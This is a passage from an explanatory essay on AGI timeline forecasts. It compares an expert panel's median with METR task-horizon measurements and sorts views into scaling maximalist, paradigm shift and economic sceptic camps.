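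The expert panel's median, like the Metaculus median, comes without a mechanism. The panellists do give reasons, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports over 460,000 words of them from the first three surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute also designed questions for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* about whether AI that improves AI could cause an explosion of capabilities. But two experts may both say 2050 for different reasons, one because she expects two new paradigms and the other because he expects slow regulators. The median may not represent any one panellist's view, so it comes with no list of obstacles and no stated result that would require the panel to change it.

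The panel does make predictions that people can check sooner. It forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The median expert also expected this measure to reach eight hours by 2030. That is 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours, so even at METR's older pace of seven months per doubling, the measure would get there in about September 2027. The experts must have expected progress on it to slow down a lot, or doubted that METR would be able to keep measuring it. If progress doesn't slow down, that would be a reason to trust their AGI date slightly less, but only slightly, because software tasks are a small part of what their definition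 requires.

### Three camps

Sarma and colleagues sort views about AGI into three camps. The camps differ in their reasons, which makes them more useful than a list of dates.

| Camp | What its members believe | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Current methods are enough, with more computation, small improvements and help from AI in research | AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s |
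| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Deep learning is sound but needs some specific new ideas | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, sceptical end | Deep learning has fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptics | AI may improve quickly, but institutions and the physical world will slow its effects | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

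They place LeCun among the paradigm shift advocates and Marcus at that camp's sceptical end. Sutskever's forecast of five to twenty years would fit there too, since he thinks nobody yet knows how to build the system he predicts.

*AI 2027* is their main example of scaling maximalism, and the AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts still fit that label. But the label understates the role of AI research in those forecasts. Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't need today's methods to be enough for AGI, as long as those methods can produce AI that finds better ones.

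The expert median is harder to place. 2050 is on the border between the two kinds of paradigm shift advocate, and the overall even chance in the late 2050s fits the sceptical kind. But the definition requires a product that people can buy at a reasonable price, which brings in some of the economic sceptics' concerns. The panel's median expert also gives AGI roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, which is enough to justify the cheap preparations in the earlier example, even for someone who accepts the panel's date.
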